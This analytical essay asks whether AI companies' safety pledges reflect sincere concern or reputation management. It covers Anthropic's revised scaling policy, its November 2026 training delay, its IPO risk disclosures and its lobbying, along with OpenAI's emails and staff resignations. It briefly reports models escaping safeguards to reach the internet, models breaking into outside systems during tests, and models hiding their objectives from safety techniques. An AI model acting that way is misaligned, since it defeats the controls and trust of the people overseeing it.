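Version 3, published on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves most of the strictest requirements into the second group. In exchange, the company promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every few months, a report on the risks from its models, with outside review in some cases. TIME reported that Anthropic would still consider a delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared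 Kaplan, a co-founder, told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting, gave the fullest defence of the change in a LessWrong post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the funder Open Philanthropy, helped develop the idea of such policies before joining Anthropic in 2025, and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He writes that he had pushed for the change for about a year and expected it to upset people.

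Karnofsky denies that Anthropic ever made an irrevocable commitment. He says the company could always revise the policy and had always said it might if other developers did not follow. But he concedes that readers could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

His main argument is about how deadlines affect the people who must meet them. The old policy required strong defences against jailbreaks before Anthropic released a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. This was hard but possible, and he counts it as a success because it forced several teams to work together and they built the defences in time. He thinks the record on protecting model weights is mixed.

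Requirements at the higher levels, by contrast, called for things like security against the best-resourced governments, which he doubts any company could achieve in the time available. In his view, a deadline that nobody can meet tempts people to argue that the model hasn't reached the threshold, or that some weaker measure satisfies the rule, rather than making them work harder. It also diverts safety staff from useful work into defending those arguments. He also rejects the suggestion that Anthropic should have waited until the last moment to change the policy, because the pressure to describe its models as safer than they were would have grown in the meantime.

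He thinks stopping unilaterally would usually do more harm than good. Other companies would carry on, the less careful ones would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the position that lets it do safety research on the best models and influence policy.

An episode from May 2025 supports Karnofsky's account of the temptation. Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under its third level of safeguards. About a week before the release, the company narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer required protection against employees with sophisticated means of stealing the model's weights. It then announced that it had met the standard. Karnofsky's critics can also cite this episode, because Anthropic loosened a promise just as it began to apply.

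Critics mainly reply that the purpose of a commitment is to bind its maker when it would rather not comply. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors. If competition is enough reason to drop the promise to pause, the promise would never have applied in any realistic situation.

Other people had relied on Anthropic's promise too. In October 2023, *RSPs are pauses done right*, an essay by Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, argued that supporters of a pause in AI development should back policies like the company's. Some researchers took jobs there partly on that understanding, so the impression that Karnofsky regrets had been useful to Anthropic. Mowshowitz objected in February that the company had benefited from the promise for more than two years and had then withdrawn it before it required much sacrifice.

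Chris Painter of METR welcomed the risk reports but warned TIME of a "frog-boiling" effect. If no threshold triggers a stop, danger can increase gradually without anyone ever having to sound an alarm.

Karnofsky has a large financial interest in Anthropic through a family connection, but his account is specific enough to argue with and concedes points that a press officer would have avoided. His best evidence against a purely reputational motive is that Anthropic changed its pledge openly and accepted a day of headlines about a broken promise. A company that cared only about its image would have kept the pledge's wording and quietly decided that no model had reached the threshold.

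By then, however, keeping the promise through a long pause would have cost many billions of dollars, while dropping it brought only those headlines and the anger of people who mostly kept using Claude. A company that made the promise sincerely and one that made it for financial gain would both have dropped it under those conditions, for different reasons. The AI Safety Index found that Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had also weakened their promises by July.

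The timing of Version 3 probably means little. It appeared on the day Pete Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum about military uses, but it had been in preparation for a year, so it can't have been a response to that meeting.

### The delay of November 2026

Anthropic slowed down on its own nine months after it stopped promising to pause alone. On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. He wrote that Anthropic may extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

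Two other measures came with it. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

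*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build the models. A hundred people is about 2% of Anthropic's workforce, but they are among its scarcest and most expensive staff, and the company can't recover their lost months of work by reversing the decision in January.

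Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI announced its delay in September after an internal model had circumvented its safeguards to get on the internet. Anthropic's delay did not follow an incident, though the company had had incidents of its own. Anthropic disclosed in its S-1 that four of its models had got into outside computer systems during tests, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours.

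The announcement came after the MisAnthropic Statement, which appeared on the eve of Anthropic's market debut, and after over 100 protesters gathered outside the company's offices on the day of the debut. But if training was due to start in November, the company had probably decided to postpone it before most of this happened. The protests could explain why Amodei published the decision when he did, but they are a weaker explanation for the decision itself.

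Investors may already have known about the delay. Anthropic disclosed in its S-1 of 26 October that it had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month to make its weights harder to steal. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) notes that the filing identified neither the model nor the date. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) repeated the disclosure on the first day of trading. If this was the same delay, Anthropic decided on it before the sale, told investors in a passage few people noticed, and presented it to the public as news five weeks later. If it was a different one, Anthropic has postponed training twice for security, a stronger record than Amodei claimed.

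### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts how AI will develop, estimated with its model that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock 2026) uses the project's model to study the waiting period separately.

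| Measure | AI research fully automated | Nearly all office work automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after every new model | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait (60 to 90 days in the first two columns) | about 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |

A six-week delay in pretraining sets Anthropic back only a few days because its research continues. Its staff can keep testing ideas and improving existing models, and when pretraining starts in January they will have better methods than they would have had in November. The 14-day waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to each new model, but Gould and Bostock explain that researchers keep working during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In his September essay, Amodei had hoped for "an extra year or two" before the most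 dangerous capabilities arrive, and the 14-day wait adds about a tenth of a year.

These figures are guesses about a process nobody has seen. Both sets come from the same model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. They also measure only postponement, and leave out the better security and alignment that Anthropic gave as its reasons for the delay. For example, security work done in December could prevent a theft of the weights in February.

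Olle Häggström, who has long written about the dangers of AI, is not reassured by that. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the industry to a car doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had taken the September essay as a proposal to slow to 50, though he thought the only sane course was to stop. After reading the new one, he revised the figure to 85.

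### What the delay is evidence of

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened that morning, Nolan reports. They were up about 8% at $98.85 in early trading, after falling below the $83 offer price the week before, according to Reuters figures in Parekh (2026), *AI*. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, a 7% rise is roughly $100 billion, compared with about $7.5 billion for six weeks of Anthropic's entire revenue at the August rate.

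For people who think that pledges protect investments, this is close to a demonstration of their view. Investors had just paid for the company, worried about an accident or a theft, and were pleased to hear that it was being careful. In the S-1, the company had presented the earlier delay partly as protection for intellectual property, which any owner would want. If being believed is worth $100 billion and the delay costs a small fraction of that, a company that cared only about money would delay too, so the announcement fails as a costly signal.

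One morning's trading is weak evidence. Nolan notes that rumours had circulated all weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, which could have excited investors far more than a delay did. The shares had also been swinging widely since their debut. Amodei could not have known that the shares would rise. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard had expected investors to react badly to safety decisions that hurt profits, and a chief executive whose company had been public for only eleven days had reason to fear the same.

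The timing of the delay announcement fits poorly with the theory that Anthropic uses safety to sell itself. A good reputation mattered most to the company before 19 November, when it was seeking $81 billion from the public, yet it waited until it had the money to announce the delay. A cynic could answer that a prominent delay might have lowered the offer price, or that lawyers dislike announcements during a share sale. Both are plausible, but the first assumes that caution puts investors off, which contradicts the idea that it attracts them.

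There is more evidence for the charge that Anthropic wants to shape the rules. Amodei wrote that the company had acted "as a demonstration of our belief" in five principles for legislation, which take up much of the same essay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post noticed that the delay would end at about the time the new Congress arrived. But Amodei also asks for laws that would bind Anthropic at least as tightly as its rivals. These would let the government block a model before its release and let states go further in most areas. That request would be odd if the delay was meant to pre-empt regulation.

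Those who believe Anthropic is sincere can point out that it could have started training in November without breaking a promise, because it had withdrawn the promise in February. In October, Mowshowitz had concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that people who think a safer developer improves the odds would delay modestly, moving more slowly than they could but not so slowly that somebody worse takes the lead.

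That argument explains the small size of the delay, but its weakness is that it would explain a delay of almost any size. Mowshowitz has given Anthropic credit for some stands that required sacrifice, but in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) he adds that circumstances sometimes force the company's decisions in ways that aren't obvious.

The pledge is also hard to enforce. A third commenter asked whether anyone could know that this was not safetywashing, since Anthropic might just have finished one round of pretraining and be using its chips for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose such a brazen pretence. Anthropic now also has outside evaluators working inside the company with access similar to its employees', and they could in principle confirm what the chips were doing in December. But Anthropic alone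 will decide in January whether its progress is satisfactory, and it will face no penalty for being too easily satisfied.

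## What companies tell investors, lawmakers and their own staff

Anthropic will have to explain whatever it decides in January to shareholders who want returns and to a public that fears accidents. A company that believes its own warnings should tell both groups roughly the same thing, including the parts they would rather not hear, while one that is only managing its image has a reason to emphasize danger when talking to the public, growth when talking to investors and flexibility when talking to lawmakers.

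A company can describe the same pledge differently to different audiences without misleading any of them, just as a surgeon can truthfully describe an operation one way to the patient and another way to the hospital's accountant. It is more revealing if the company contradicts itself on a matter of fact, or asks for a law in public and a weaker one in private. Public documents are a poor test, since a company that cares about its image will be careful in those too. Papers that a company never expected outsiders to see are better evidence, but they are scarce, and whoever releases them usually has a motive for doing so.

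### What Anthropic told investors about the danger

Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026, a few weeks after Amodei argued for slowing the most advanced AI (PBS News, *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The risk factors, which tell investors what could go wrong, fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages (Ortutay, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, 2026).

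Lansing quotes the central passage, in which Anthropic writes that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic thinks the risk is greatest if people misuse such systems or let them act with little supervision.

Other warnings are more concrete. Claude writes much of Anthropic's code and does a growing share of its research, including on safety. Nolan reports that a model with unintended aims could therefore damage the work meant to control it. Anthropic says its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, for instance by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It adds that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s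 IPO statement*, highlights the company's admission that it might not notice a sharp acceleration in its own progress "until after it has occurred".

Anthropic's leaders and staff have been blunter outside the S-1. Ortutay recalls that Amodei has estimated a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity, and that he warned in September that AI might be six to twelve months away from being able to direct a swarm of agents to seize the whole internet. Evan Hubinger wrote in the same month that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to The State of AI. In the S-1 passage, the company describes the same danger but attributes the worry to unnamed people and doesn't say that it shares it.

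Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic plays down the danger "quite a lot", as well as what it would give up to reduce it. He complains that existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice, and that the company mostly treats alignment as a routine problem. He thinks Anthropic wants credit for a great mission while sounding "as much as possible like a normal company". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, instead finds the document unusually candid and calls its risk factors the wildest in the history of share offerings.

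Mills compared the S-1 with other companies' filings, while Mowshowitz compared it with what Anthropic's own people say. Mowshowitz's comparison is more relevant to the question of consistency. But he also thinks the danger is very great, so he would probably find almost any lawyer-approved document too mild.

Lansing suggests that the S-1 made Anthropic more honest in public. When Jacob Coxon resigned from the company in September and warned about extinction, Anthropic had already submitted a confidential draft to the regulator, so Amodei could hardly deny that the company had such concerns. But Amodei played down the risk on television that month, which suggests that any constraint from the filing was weak.

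### What it told them about reputation, politics and slowing down

Anthropic made the shared-reputation argument to investors. It wrote that even if its own models did no harm, a serious incident involving any company's advanced AI could cause "broad reputational damage to the AI industry", a public backlash and sweeping regulation. It also warned that a safety controversy, "whether actual or perceived", could badly hurt its business regardless of fault. Nolan found that the listed risks also included Amodei's personal reputation.

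These passages confirm that Anthropic has a strong financial reason to care what people think about AI safety. They don't show that Anthropic made its pledges for that reason, since a company founded purely out of fear of AI would face the same risk and have to disclose it.

Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that its AI safety advocacy could bring political backlash, including investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The company said it expected to continue its advocacy anyway. It did not name President Trump, who had mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel" in September. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*, thinks Anthropic is right to worry about its regulatory future.

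Anthropic also told investors that the rules it supports could "slow our growth relative to competitors", and that regulators had used its disclosures to scrutinise it more closely than less open companies. This passage is modest evidence against David Sacks's claim that Anthropic's lobbying is a scheme to burden its rivals, because it would be odd to describe such a scheme this way to investors who would profit from it. The evidence is only modest because exaggerating a disadvantage in a list of risks is legally safe.

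On slowing down, Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as saying that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but leave the rest of Amodei's September proposals to the industry. He adds that recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Mills notes that Anthropic also admits that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that their abilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability" to build suitable safety measures.

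This is all consistent with what Anthropic had told the public. Amodei's essay had also asked the whole industry to slow down, and the company had dropped its commitments to pause alone in February. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that Anthropic raised $30 billion that same month from investors, who therefore had no reason to expect long unilateral delays. The announcement of 30 November went slightly beyond what the S-1 had led Mowshowitz to expect. If Anthropic believed that caution raised its share price, we would expect it to have promised investors more caution before the sale.

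### Warnings written by lawyers

Securities lawyers draft risk factors mainly to protect the company from lawsuits. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) names Wilson Sonsini as the law firm for Anthropic's offering, and Cooley and Wachtell as the firms for the one OpenAI has been preparing. In September, Semafor's writers drafted their own risk factor on the end of civilisation because they were curious how the lawyers would word it.

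Suppose a risk has a one in 100,000 chance of coming true, and a company that had not disclosed it to investors would then face $10 billion in claims. The expected cost of leaving it out is $100,000. A lawyer can write a paragraph about it for much less, so the company includes one even though nobody there expects the event. Shareholders could not sue after human extinction, but after a smaller disaster they might claim that the company had hidden how dangerous its technology was.

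Warnings also protect the optimistic parts of a filing, because American courts generally don't hold a company liable for a forecast that turns out wrong if specific warnings accompanied it. A company that privately thought extinction was unrealistic would still have good reason to include Anthropic's paragraph.

The State of AI argues that the filing changed the nature of Anthropic's warnings. For five years the company could discuss existential risk with few consequences, and doing so had set it apart from its competitors. Now its officers and directors had to sign a description of the danger, and some of the world's largest banks had to sell shares on the basis of it. But signing only discourages a company from understating a risk, because investors who lose money can sue. The company can still safely overstate one, so a reassuring sentence in an S-1 is stronger evidence of what the company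 believes than an alarming one.

Alarming statements made outside the filing carry some legal risk. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that its public statements about AI's risks "may be used against us in litigation". Hubinger's remark therefore exposed the company to more legal risk than the corresponding passage in the S-1 did.

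Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School who keeps a register of harms from AI, objects that the S-1 describes every harm as a possible cost to Anthropic. Carpenter quotes a typical passage, which says that an error in one Claude model could spread to its successors and become hard to detect, and that the company's ability to release useful models "could be adversely affected" as a result. The form is for disclosing risks to investors, so even a company with entirely selfless motives would have to describe harms this way, and such sentences don't show that Anthropic sees a disaster mainly as a business problem.

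Accounts of things that have already happened are more reliable, because companies can be held liable for presenting a known problem as a mere possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, for continuing to describe privacy failures as a risk after it knew about a flaw in its Google+ network. Alphabet later paid $350 million to settle. Anthropic's disclosures that four of its models had broken into outside systems, and that it had delayed training a new model, are therefore better evidence than its general warnings. These disclosures establish what happened but not how worried anyone was.

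Investors seem to have treated the warnings as routine. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports that the shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day.

### How other companies describe the same danger

Anthropic's section on risks is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for the one Meta published before its own share offering, according to Mills. Meta went public in 2012, as Facebook, and such documents have grown longer since. The quantum computing company Quantinuum's section is 50,400 words long, though few people expect quantum computers to cause a global catastrophe.

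Microsoft told investors in 2018 that its AI might be biased or controversial and could cause "brand or reputational harm". Alphabet warned a few months later that AI products could raise ethical and legal problems and "may negatively affect our brands". Both companies described AI as a threat to their reputations. Yet DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg had called AI his number one risk for the century before Google bought the company. In 2023 DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

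Alphabet's lawyers may have an innocent reason for treating AI as one risk among dozens, because most of the company's revenue comes from advertising, whereas Anthropic sells only AI.

SpaceX is harder to excuse, because it now owns the former xAI, and Elon Musk has warned of "civilization destruction". Ortutay reports that the risk factors in its filing took up 38 of more than 250 pages. Mills writes that no company in modern history had gone to such existential extremes as Anthropic when selling shares. If she is right, SpaceX, which had filed earlier, told investors less about extinction than Musk has told the public. According to The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026), SpaceX, like Anthropic, discussed the importance of strong relationships. Anthropic is the most consistent of the companies compared here, even if Mowshowitz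 is right that it toned down its warnings.

### What companies ask lawmakers for

A company that supports regulation in general commits itself to nothing until somebody drafts a bill. Sam Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that an agency should license the most powerful models, and he repeated his call for rules on a tour of world capitals. A month later, TIME published documents from the European Commission showing that OpenAI had sent officials a seven-page paper in September 2022. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its leading language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system. High-risk systems faced the strictest duties in the draft EU AI Act.

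OpenAI replied that the officials had asked for its views and that the draft had changed considerably since then. OpenAI wrote the paper before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman testified, so it could have changed its mind by then.

In May 2025 Altman told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI, reversing his 2023 advice to senators in favour of licensing. Chinese competitors had become stronger, and he could sincerely have come to fear them more. But OpenAI's models had also become more capable, which by his reasoning in 2023 made a licence more necessary, and the company had far more to lose from waiting for one.

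In 2024, California's SB 1047 would have made large developers test their models for catastrophic risks. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, said it would require the companies to do what they had already promised. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, responded that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had repeatedly called for regulation but now opposed this bill. OpenAI said they had misrepresented its position.

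A company can sincerely keep a voluntary promise and still think a particular law is badly written. OpenAI's preference for a federal law would have been more convincing if Congress had been about to pass one. Musk supported SB 1047 even though it would have applied to xAI. His support matched his public warnings better than anything his competitors did, and better than xAI's own record on safety reports.

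The following year OpenAI asked California's governor to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had joined a federal testing agreement or the European code of practice. Only large companies were likely to have done either. During the debate over SB 53, OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode, the advocacy group where Nathan Calvin works, and Calvin himself, demanding his private messages about the bill, among other things. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk, who was suing the company, was behind its critics. Encode denied any connection with him. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on keeping to its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

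*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic of a similar inconsistency. It says the company cultivates an image as a supporter of strong oversight while lobbying against an independent agency, whistleblower protections and enforcement before harm occurs. The post also accuses Anthropic's Jack Clark of falsely claiming that RAISE, a New York bill, would hurt small companies. If the post is right about the lobbying, Anthropic wanted weaker rules than its reputation suggests. However, it publicly opposed the first version of SB 1047, so anyone could compare its position with its image.

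Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill is better evidence of what the company asks for in private. Under the draft, Lansing reports, officials could have gone to court to block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. In a public essay six weeks after the leak, Amodei called for the government to have the power to block models before release, and for states to keep more freedom than the draft gave them. The company's next draft should help show whether it listened to its critics, as Anthony Cimino had promised it would, or offered the public a tougher version than it had offered Congress.

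Anthropic supports outside testing, but Britain's AI Security Institute had not received Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to a Financial Times report cited by City AM. A government spokesperson said the institute still worked closely with the company. In September the British minister Darren Jones called for an international treaty on superintelligence. He wrote that the debate ranged from fears of "the end of humanity" to claims of "marketing hype" before share sales, and that governments had to act either way.

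### Money for elections

Donations are more informative than speeches because they help elect people who will write binding rules. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a new political group that wanted a single, light set of national rules in place of state laws. The group reported raising $125 million by the end of the year. Meta set aside about $65 million for its own groups to work in state elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

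OpenAI told its staff that the company would not fund such groups, so Brockman's donation is evidence about him more than about his employer. Still, he helps run a company that has promised to manage catastrophic risks, and he paid to keep states from requiring much the same thing. This fits the idea that voluntary pledges are meant to pre-empt regulation, but it also fits a sincere belief that fifty different laws would slow useful work without making anyone safer, which is roughly what Leading the Future and Meta say in public. Meta passes the consistency test here, which shows only that its stated dislike of state rules is sincere.

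Anthropic's donation also matched its public position, and the company told investors that it would probably make more donations. The sum was about 0.005% of the $380 billion at which investors had just valued Anthropic, so a company that cared only about its image could easily have afforded it. But the donation made enemies in a government that was already threatening Anthropic's contracts. If the candidates it supported pass strict laws, Anthropic will have to obey them, though Sacks would reply that its rivals will have to as well.

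### Private papers from OpenAI's early years

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming it had betrayed the nonprofit mission he helped to fund. Both sides have since released or filed private messages, which are the most direct evidence outsiders have had of what an AI company's leaders privately thought.

Some of the messages support the view that the founders were sincere. In May 2015, seven months before they announced OpenAI, Altman wrote to Musk that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. He added that the new laboratory would "aggressively support all regulation", and a month later he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". These messages were private, so they weren't meant to impress customers, but Altman did hope to win over Musk, who was wealthy and already worried about AI.

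OpenAI's founders considered appearances when deciding how much funding to announce. In November 2015, Musk told his colleagues to announce much more than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. OpenAI then announced that its backers had committed $1 billion. OpenAI later said the nonprofit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

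In January 2016, OpenAI had just told the public that it would encourage its researchers to publish their work. Ilya Sutskever wrote in an email that month that the company should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI, and that it would be fine not to share the science. His reason was safety, as he was replying to concerns that publishing the recipe for a dangerous AI would help unscrupulous people. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered, "Yup." Sutskever therefore supported openness partly because it would help OpenAI hire people, which the company had not mentioned to them.

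Even OpenAI's founders had trouble judging one another's motives. In September 2017, during an argument over who would control the company, Sutskever and Brockman asked Altman in an email, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI as capable as people in every area.) If they couldn't tell after working with him for almost two years, an outsider is unlikely to be able to tell from press releases.

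Two months later Brockman wrote in his diary that he didn't want to tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they turned it into a business within three months, "it was a lie". The entry shows that Brockman knew the promise might soon be false and was uncomfortable about making it. A judge cited the diary in January 2026 when she allowed the case to go to a jury. OpenAI says Musk's lawyers quoted the diary out of context, and that Musk himself had agreed in 2017 that the organisation needed a profit-making arm.

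Sutskever confirmed in testimony that he wrote a 2023 memo to OpenAI's independent directors accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He acknowledged that much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer. He signed a letter asking for Altman's return within days of voting to dismiss him.

Lawyers chose these documents from a much larger set because each one helped their client. Musk owned a competing AI company when he sued, and OpenAI was defending a restructuring worth many billions of dollars. The documents are mostly about control and money in OpenAI's first few years. Nobody has forced Anthropic, Google or Meta to open their files in the same way, so it would be unfair to conclude that OpenAI's founders were unusually calculating.

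### People who left

Employees see much that outsiders can't, but for years many were not free to describe it. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had told departing staff they could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he believed he was giving up most of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, and OpenAI released its former staff from the agreements. Two months later Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses and said it would not enforce them. Former employees' silence before then is therefore weak evidence that they were satisfied.

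Coxon's resignation in September 2026 drew far more attention than most. He warned that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives", Semafor reports, and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. In its official response, Anthropic stressed the strength of its safeguards and its openness about risk.

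Hubinger was talking about how dangerous AI could become, while Anthropic's spokesperson was comparing the company with its competitors. Anthropic could have the industry's best safeguards and still have no plan for controlling superintelligence, as Hubinger admitted. But people who heard only the official reply would have been much less worried than those who read Hubinger's.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Robinson's criticism carries particular weight because he helped produce the documents OpenAI uses to show the public that it keeps its promises. His criticism doesn't mean the reports were false, since a badly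 run company can still produce accurate reports.

People who resign in public are not representative of employees. Satisfied employees rarely say so publicly, and someone who leaves after a dispute may remember the company as worse than it was. Those who stay have the opposite bias, especially at Anthropic, where many have shares worth millions. Yet Coxon, who had left, and Hubinger, who had stayed, described the danger in almost the same terms. They agreed much less about whether Anthropic should be building the technology at all.

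## How to tell a reputational motive from sincere concern

Hubinger and Coxon both knew Anthropic from the inside but reached different conclusions about working there, so outsiders will probably learn more by asking about a particular pledge than by asking whether a company is sincere. The useful question is whether the company would keep that pledge if doing so put it at a disadvantage and nobody could see. Outsiders can almost never observe a company in that position, but six tests can bring them closer to an answer.

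### Six tests

One test is what the company gave up. If Anthropic expected to lose a lot of business when it refused the Pentagon's terms, its leaders valued their two limits at least as much as that business. The test can mislead because only the net loss counts, and admirers may reward a sacrifice in ways that outsiders can't add up. Outsiders also tend to get the figures from the company, which has a reason to exaggerate its losses. A precaution that requires little sacrifice isn't a sign of bad faith, since a sincere company would take it too.

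A promise is better evidence of sincere concern if outsiders could catch the company breaking it, because a company that expected to break it would have chosen vaguer words. Rosenstock uses "fakeability" for the opposite quality, which is how easily somebody could send a signal without doing what it stands for. But judging promises by whether outsiders can check them favours whatever is easy to count. Anyone could see that xAI had exceeded its limit on lying, though the limit had little to do with danger. Sometimes outsiders can check only the paperwork. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares Anthropic's safety report on two of its 2026 models with its earlier reports and with some from OpenAI and Google. The reviewers judged how open and checkable the documents were and did not test the models, so a company could do well in such a review even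 if its own tests had missed something.

The timing test checks whether a company acted when it learned of a danger or only when the public did. It doesn't work when the company and the public learn of the danger at the same time, as in an accident. It also misleads anyone who mistakes the date of an announcement for the date of the decision. For Anthropic's training delay of November 2026, those dates were probably weeks apart.

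Comparing what a company tells different audiences shows whether it changes its account of the facts to suit the listener. But a company can be consistent and still selfish, for instance if it opposes a law both in public and in private to protect its profits. Inconsistency can also be innocent, since the people in a company of several thousand don't all believe the same thing. Private papers will also become less revealing, because executives who have seen other companies' emails read out in court will write their own more carefully.

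The best evidence of a company's motive is how it behaves when outsiders aren't watching, and OpenAI's record is mixed. It did not deliver the computing power it had promised its Superalignment team, but two years later it cancelled a model because of faults that only its own staff had seen. Outsiders learn about such cases from leaks, lawsuits and the company's own announcements. None of these gives a fair sample, because companies disclose the cases in which they behaved well and aggrieved former employees disclose the others. A company may also neglect a promise because nobody was in charge of it, which can look like bad faith.

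The last test is what a company does when its rivals drop a precaution. If it then drops its own, its pledge depended on what others did. Anthropic now states this condition openly. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) quotes its revised promise to delay dangerous models "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The test can mislead, because a sincere company may decide that stopping alone would help nobody, while a company that cares only about its image may keep the precaution to get credit for being the last careful one. A company that relaxes a safeguard but also campaigns for a law that would restore it for everybody, itself included, gives better evidence of sincerity than one that only relaxes it.

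### Four ways to pay for a promise

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) offered a more systematic way to judge such acts in *Decoding Intentions*, a paper for CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that studies security and new technology. They wrote it mainly for governments trying to judge the intentions of other governments and of AI companies. They define a costly signal as a statement or act that the sender cannot back down from without political, reputational or financial loss. The approach comes from the study of international conflict. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* explains that war can result when nobody can send a credible signal.

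| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | If it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Building facilities for testing |
| Instalment costs | Later, as it keeps the promise | Continuing checks on AI systems or on the use of chips |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can earn some back | Investing in models that people can interpret |

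An observer using this method works out what a company has agreed to give up and when it must do so. The observer then considers the company's other actions, because one signal can contradict another.

CSET's definition of a costly signal is too broad to identify a company's motive. It includes public pledges that a company keeps only because breaking them would be embarrassing. A government that only wants the promised tests done can rely on such a pledge, but the pledge doesn't show whether the company cares about the harm. To judge that, an outsider needs to see an act that is easier to bear for a company that cares than for one that doesn't.

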